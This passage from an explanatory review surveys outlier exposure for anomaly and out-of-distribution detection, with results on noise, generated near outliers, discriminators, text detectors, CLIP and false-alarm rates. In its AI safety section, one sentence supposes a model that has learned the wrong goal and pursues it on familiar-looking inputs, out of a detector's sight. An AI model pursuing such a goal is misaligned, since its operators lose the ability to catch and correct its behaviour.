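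They tested this on network attacks, two medical datasets, MVTec-AD and harmful text. In each case they trained a plain classifier on normal data and one known type of anomaly, then tested it mainly on other types. Adding as many noise points as there were real training examples improved the results for 19 of 24 unknown types of anomaly.

Network attacks are the clearest case. Scores here are areas under the precision–recall curve, where a random detector's score equals the share of anomalies in the test data. For denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, a random detector scores 0.431. The classifier scored 0.345 without noise, worse than random, and 0.793 with it. Adding just one random point per thousand real examples raised the score to 0.744. But noise worsened detection of the known type of attack, whose score fell from 0.609 to 0.513 with this small amount and to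 0.298 with 20 times as much noise as real data.

Noise helped Deep SAD, the predecessor of HSC, on only 9 of the 24 unknown types. Lau and colleagues suggest that noise combines poorly with Deep SAD's autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. Another possible reason is that Deep SAD already treats everything far from its centre as anomalous, so training on noise can improve it less.

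This doesn't show that noise is a useful source of outlier *images*, because for MVTec-AD the researchers first used a pre-trained network to turn each photograph into 1,024 numbers, then added the noise to those numbers instead of the pixels. Their theory also doesn't explain why so little noise works. They prove that the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate is very slow in high dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions and the theorem's two other constants set to 1, halving the error bound would take more than 2⁵¹³ times as much data.

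### Outliers that resemble the normal data

Noise covers the whole space thinly. The opposite strategy is to concentrate outliers near the normal data. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) argue that good outliers should be varied and similar to the normal data, but clearly show something else.

A one-dimensional version of their argument shows why distance matters. Suppose the normal data lie around 0 and the future anomalies around 3. If the training outliers lie around 10, the best boundary between the training groups is at 5, and the classifier misses most of the anomalies. If the outliers lie around 3, the boundary moves to 1.5, and the classifier catches most of them. Variety matters because the anomalies could instead lie around −3, and a classifier trained only on outliers to the right of the normal data would miss them, however close those outliers were.

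To make such outliers, Mirzaei and colleagues start from the name of the normal class and find related words, such as "nail" for "screw", or add a defect to the name, as in "broken screw". They then add noise to a normal image and use an image generator to turn it into one that matches the new words. A filter discards results that still look too much like the normal class.

They mainly aim to resist adversarial attacks, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image to fool the detector, so they train on attacked images. The table compares the AUC, in percent, with different outliers. "Average" covers these four datasets plus Fashion-MNIST and brain scans.

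| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | MVTec-AD | Chest X-rays | Average | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4 | 60.1 | 41.9 | 40.7 | 54.8 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 62.7 | 76.6 | 36.5 |
| Generated near outliers | 87.4 | 99.4 | 61.5 | 79.6 | 85.1 | 65.6 |

The generated outliers help a lot with X-rays and digits, which look nothing like web photographs. They make almost no difference on CIFAR-10, probably because ordinary photographs already resemble the normal data closely enough. This similarity may largely explain why random images do so well on the standard benchmarks. The generated outliers don't solve detecting factory defects, where they do slightly worse than ImageNet photographs on images without attacks.

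Liznerski and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Among their single outliers, images with colours similar to the normal data were more often among the worst. They note that earlier work found near outliers useful, but suggest this may not hold when outliers are scarce.

The two findings are compatible, because the experiments differ in at least two ways besides the adversarial training. "Near" means similar colours in one and related content in the other, and one uses a single outlier while the other generates a whole training set. The number of outliers may matter most. If a single outlier shares most of its properties with the normal data, the network has to rely on the remaining differences, which may be accidental, like the extra blue in the picture of the sea. Many near outliers would differ from the normal data in many accidental ways, leaving the content as the only consistent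 difference. Testing this would require varying both the closeness and the number of outliers in the same experiment, which neither group did.

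## What the result means for detecting unfamiliar inputs to AI systems

A trained model gives an answer to every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Hofmann and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise BBC articles and then given articles from CNN. A common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives the example of identifying bacteria from DNA. In real samples, 60% to 80% of the sequences can come from kinds of bacteria that nobody has studied, and a classifier has to label each of these as a kind it knows. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would let such systems withhold the answer or pass the case to a person.

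Ruff and colleagues made no claims about AI safety, so applying their result to deployed AI systems is an extrapolation. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch only some failures. A model that has learned the wrong goal can pursue it on inputs that look exactly like its training data, and the detector would not flag those inputs.

### Many known classes instead of one

Researchers call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The normal data in OOD detection usually cover many classes, rather than the single class used in the 2020 experiments, and the system already includes a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell those classes apart.

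A simple way to use the labels to detect unfamiliar inputs is to flag those the classifier is unsure about, but classifiers can be confidently wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. The network had learned only what separates cars from trucks, which didn't help it recognise something that was neither. Training with outliers could supply the missing information.

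Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with essentially the plain classifier of the 2020 paper. They pooled all ten CIFAR-10 classes as normal data and took their outliers from OpenImages, a large public collection of photographs. They called the trained model a discriminator to distinguish it from the classifier that sorts images into the ten classes. They built one version as a separate network and another as an extra output of the classifier's network, trained together with the classifier.

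The main measure was FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positives", where a "positive" is a normal input. The experimenter sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, then measures the share of outliers that also pass. Lower is better, and a detector that ignored its input would score 95%.

| Method | Mean FPR95 over seven test sets | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | 53.0 | 60.4 |
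| Separate discriminator | 23.5 | 83.8 |
| Jointly trained discriminator | 19.6 | 77.5 |
| Jointly trained discriminator and its classifier | 16.1 | 58.7 |
| Jointly trained discriminator and an ordinary classifier | 16.0 | 58.5 |
| Standard outlier exposure | 15.2 | 54.1 |

On average, the discriminators let through less than half as many outliers as the ordinary classifier did. However, the seven test sets include two kinds of noise and a set of classroom photographs, and every method trained with outliers made no errors on these. On CIFAR-100, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10, both discriminators did worse than the ordinary classifier's confidence. With the datasets swapped, so that CIFAR-100 was normal and CIFAR-10 anomalous, the jointly trained discriminator had an FPR95 of 95.3%, no better than chance.

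Combining the discriminator with a classifier fixes part of this. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the score that standard outlier exposure would compute with unlimited training data. Let p be the probability that an input is normal and not a training outlier, and let m be the highest class probability, assuming that the input is normal. With K classes, the network's confidence is

p·(m − 1/K) + 1/K.

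Suppose a clear picture of an airplane has p = 0.99 and m = 0.98. A camel, which is not among the ten classes, might have p = 0.9, because it looks more like a horse or a deer than like a random photograph. The discriminator alone would give the two images similar scores. But if the classifier splits its probability about evenly between horse and deer, m is only about 0.5. The combined score is then 0.46 for the camel and 0.97 for the airplane.

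The 2020 result only partly carries over to systems with many known classes. A plain classifier trained on random photographs is good at rejecting inputs unlike any known class, but to reject unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class, the system also needs the class labels.

### Small sets of outliers

Fort and colleagues tested how much a few outliers help a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a version of the full ImageNet collection, and then trained further to classify CIFAR-100. Without training on any outliers, the model detected CIFAR-10 images as anomalies with an AUC of 96.2%. The researchers tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96%. Training a new final layer with one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised the model's AUC to 98.7%, and ten images per class raised it to 99.5%.

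Unlike the 64 photographs in the 2020 experiment, those outliers came from the same classes as the test. Their effect therefore shows how quickly a detector can learn to recognise known kinds of anomaly, but reveals little about anomalies that nobody has seen. Learning known kinds quickly is still useful, since a team can add each new failure to the training set. The model's features also mattered a lot. Without the further training on CIFAR-100, the same ten images gave an AUC of only 88.7%.

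Hofmann and colleagues used a setting closer to the 2020 one, but with text. Their HSC-style detector, AP-OOD, works on the vectors that a language model computes for each word or part of a word. The auxiliary texts were ordinary web pages for the summarisation model and web pages with their translations for an English–French translation model. The table gives AUCs in percent.

| Model and test texts | No auxiliary texts | With auxiliary texts |
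|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, mean of four test sets | 98.9 | 99.9 (10,000 texts) |
| Translation, mean of eight test sets | 74.8 | 88.3 (100,000 texts) |
| Translation, religious texts only | 78.5 | 98.0 (100,000 texts) |
| Translation, legal texts only | 63.2 | 60.3 (100,000 texts) |

For summarisation, the AUC rose steadily with the number of auxiliary texts, although it was already high. On two of the test sets, Reddit posts and casual dialogues, even a plain classifier was nearly perfect with eight auxiliary texts. This is the closest parallel in language to the 64-image result, but Reddit posts are easy to tell from BBC articles, and AP-OOD exceeded 99.7% on both sets with no auxiliary texts.

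Even a hundred thousand outliers didn't help the translation model's detector recognise legal texts, although religious texts became easy to detect. Hofmann and colleagues say that the choice of auxiliary data is crucial because it determines where the boundary falls. They also point out that it is hard to say which texts should count as unfamiliar to a large language model, because the training data are so broad and often secret.

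Self-driving cars need to locate unfamiliar objects as well as notice them. Standard object detectors learn to treat anything outside their known classes as background, so they may ignore a sheep on the road. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add unusual objects to street photographs, then trained detectors to recognise "unusual object" as one more class.

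The experiment measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, draws accurate boxes around them and raises fewer false alarms. On a test set of real road obstacles, one detector scored 12.0 without the painted objects, 46.4 with a quarter of them and 48.7 with all of them. The full set lowered average precision on known objects from 40.4 to 38.7, while the quarter lowered it only to 40.0. These results show diminishing returns, but they don't show that a few dozen outliers would be enough, because a quarter of the set is still thousands of labelled objects.

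Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether the detectors had just learned the objects in the tests. Of the 90 kinds of object they painted, 20 also appeared in the test sets, and removing those 20 lowered this detector's scores by at most 1.5 points. For a second detector, removing 20 kinds that did *not* appear in the tests lowered scores on two test sets slightly more than removing the 20 that did, so the benefit came largely from the variety of objects.

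### Costs to the classifier

Standard outlier exposure changes the classifier itself by training it to be unsure about a large range of images. Li and colleagues found that this can make the classifier less accurate on images that show the classes it was trained on but look different from its training images. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on such images, some from other datasets and others with blur, fog, noise or similar corruptions. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%.

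This matters because a deployed system should usually cope with such changes. When a photograph of a truck is blurry, the most useful response is still to classify it as a truck.

Li and colleagues also report lower accuracy on ordinary test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no change, with 95.16% accuracy for the ordinary classifier and 95.06% with outlier exposure. The two groups used different networks and outlier collections, so the size of the drop probably depends on the setup.

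A separate detector leaves the classifier unchanged, so the classifier loses no accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results suggest that this need not make detection worse. An ordinary classifier combined with the discriminator from a second, jointly trained network had a mean FPR95 of 16.0%, about the same as the jointly trained classifier and discriminator. This approach requires running two networks instead of one.

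However, the whole system could get worse. If the detector flags the blurry truck as unfamiliar, the system withholds an answer that the classifier would have got right. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to test the separate detector on altered images of known classes and count the false alarms.

Li and colleagues also tested adding an "unseen" class to the classifier. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. This is the skewed setting from the old argument against classifiers. The failure isn't surprising with only two classes of outliers, and it doesn't show that a more varied collection would also fail.

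### Larger and harder image sets

Variety alone does not solve the problem, though. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard outlier exposure with methods that don't use outliers. Mahalanobis++, the strongest of these by AUC, measures how far an image's vector lies from those of the known classes. Each cell in the table gives the AUC, then the FPR95, both in percent.

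| Normal data | Mahalanobis++ (no outliers) | Standard outlier exposure | Shen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.9 / 19.6 | 97.5 / 13.8 | 98.7 / 4.4 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 88.1 / 49.5 | 81.6 / 61.9 | 91.1 / 36.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | – | 85.8 / 69.2 | 80.8 / 63.6 |

On CIFAR-10, standard outlier exposure beats Mahalanobis++, but with 1,000 ImageNet classes it loses by 6.5 points of AUC, even though its outliers came from the much larger ImageNet-21K. In the last row, 100 ImageNet classes were normal and 800 others supplied the outliers. There, standard outlier exposure accepted 69% of the anomalies as normal at a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal images.

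Shen and colleagues' own method also trains on outliers. It learns one compact description of the normal vectors and another of the outlier vectors, then compares how well each fits a new image. Its success with 1,000 classes suggests that outliers can still help on large problems, but the training method matters more there than it did in the 2020 experiments. The evidence in the last row is less clear because the method has a better FPR95 than standard outlier exposure but a worse AUC.

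These results show that a high score on ImageNet-30 is a poor guide to how well outlier exposure will protect a classifier with hundreds of classes. They don't contradict the 2020 finding, which concerned one normal class at a time.

### How pre-training changed the question

The 2020 experiments trained each network from scratch, so the random outliers were its only source of information about images outside the normal class. A pre-trained model already has much of this information. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet and can score how well an image matches a piece of text. In their 2022 paper, Liznerski and colleagues gave CLIP only the name of the normal class. It reached an AUC of 99.88% on ImageNet-30 with no outliers, compared with 97.7% for the plain classifier trained with its full collection of outliers.

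On that benchmark, there is no longer much reason to collect outliers. But CLIP needs a name that separates normal inputs from anomalies, and such a name doesn't always exist. For example, "screw" describes both intact and damaged screws.

CLIP also does much worse when there are many known classes and the anomalies resemble them. When Fort and colleagues gave it the names of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and tested it with CIFAR-10 images as anomalies, its AUC was 69.5%. Adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as examples of what to reject raised this to 94.7%. A list of names is even easier to collect than a few photographs, but here too the researchers took the examples from the same classes as the test anomalies.

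In these experiments, "no outliers" means only that nobody gave the detector examples marked as outliers. The model may still have seen many pictures of the same kinds of objects during pre-training. CLIP's 400 million training images almost certainly include plenty from the ImageNet-30 classes.

Li and colleagues found signs that overlap between the pre-training data and the anomalies matters. They compared 54 models, using the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as normal data and photographs of other ImageNet-21K classes as anomalies. Among the best classifiers, those whose pre-training included ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUC than the others, but almost the same classification accuracy.

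Whether it is fair to test a model on kinds of objects it was trained on depends on the purpose of the test. If a system will mostly be used on ordinary objects that its classifier doesn't cover, its designers want a model that has been trained on those objects, and the score is a useful measure. The score is much weaker evidence that the model can detect objects, diseases or attacks that did not exist when it was trained.

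Harder versions of the task remain difficult even with pre-training. The largest model in the same study was pre-trained on 142 million images. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as normal data and the best of four confidence scores, it still missed about 45% of the ImageNet anomalies at the usual threshold.

### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Benchmarks usually contain many anomalies, but anomalies may be very rare in deployment. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are anomalous, and its detector catches 95% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of the normal inputs. That is an FPR95 of 5%, which is better than nearly all the results above.

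| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Only about one alarm in 527 is real. Shen and colleagues report a 69% FPR95 for standard outlier exposure on 100 ImageNet classes. At that rate, the detector would raise the same number of false alarms but catch only about 31 of the 100 anomalies.

Such a detector can still be useful if false alarms do little harm. A human reviewer would have to check 5% of the inputs and would find 95 of the 100 anomalies. But if every alarm makes a car brake, 49,995 false alarms are unacceptable. For half its alarms to be genuine, a detector that catches 95 anomalies could wrongly flag only about one normal input in 10,500. Neither the AUC nor the FPR95 measures how many anomalies a detector catches at a threshold that strict.
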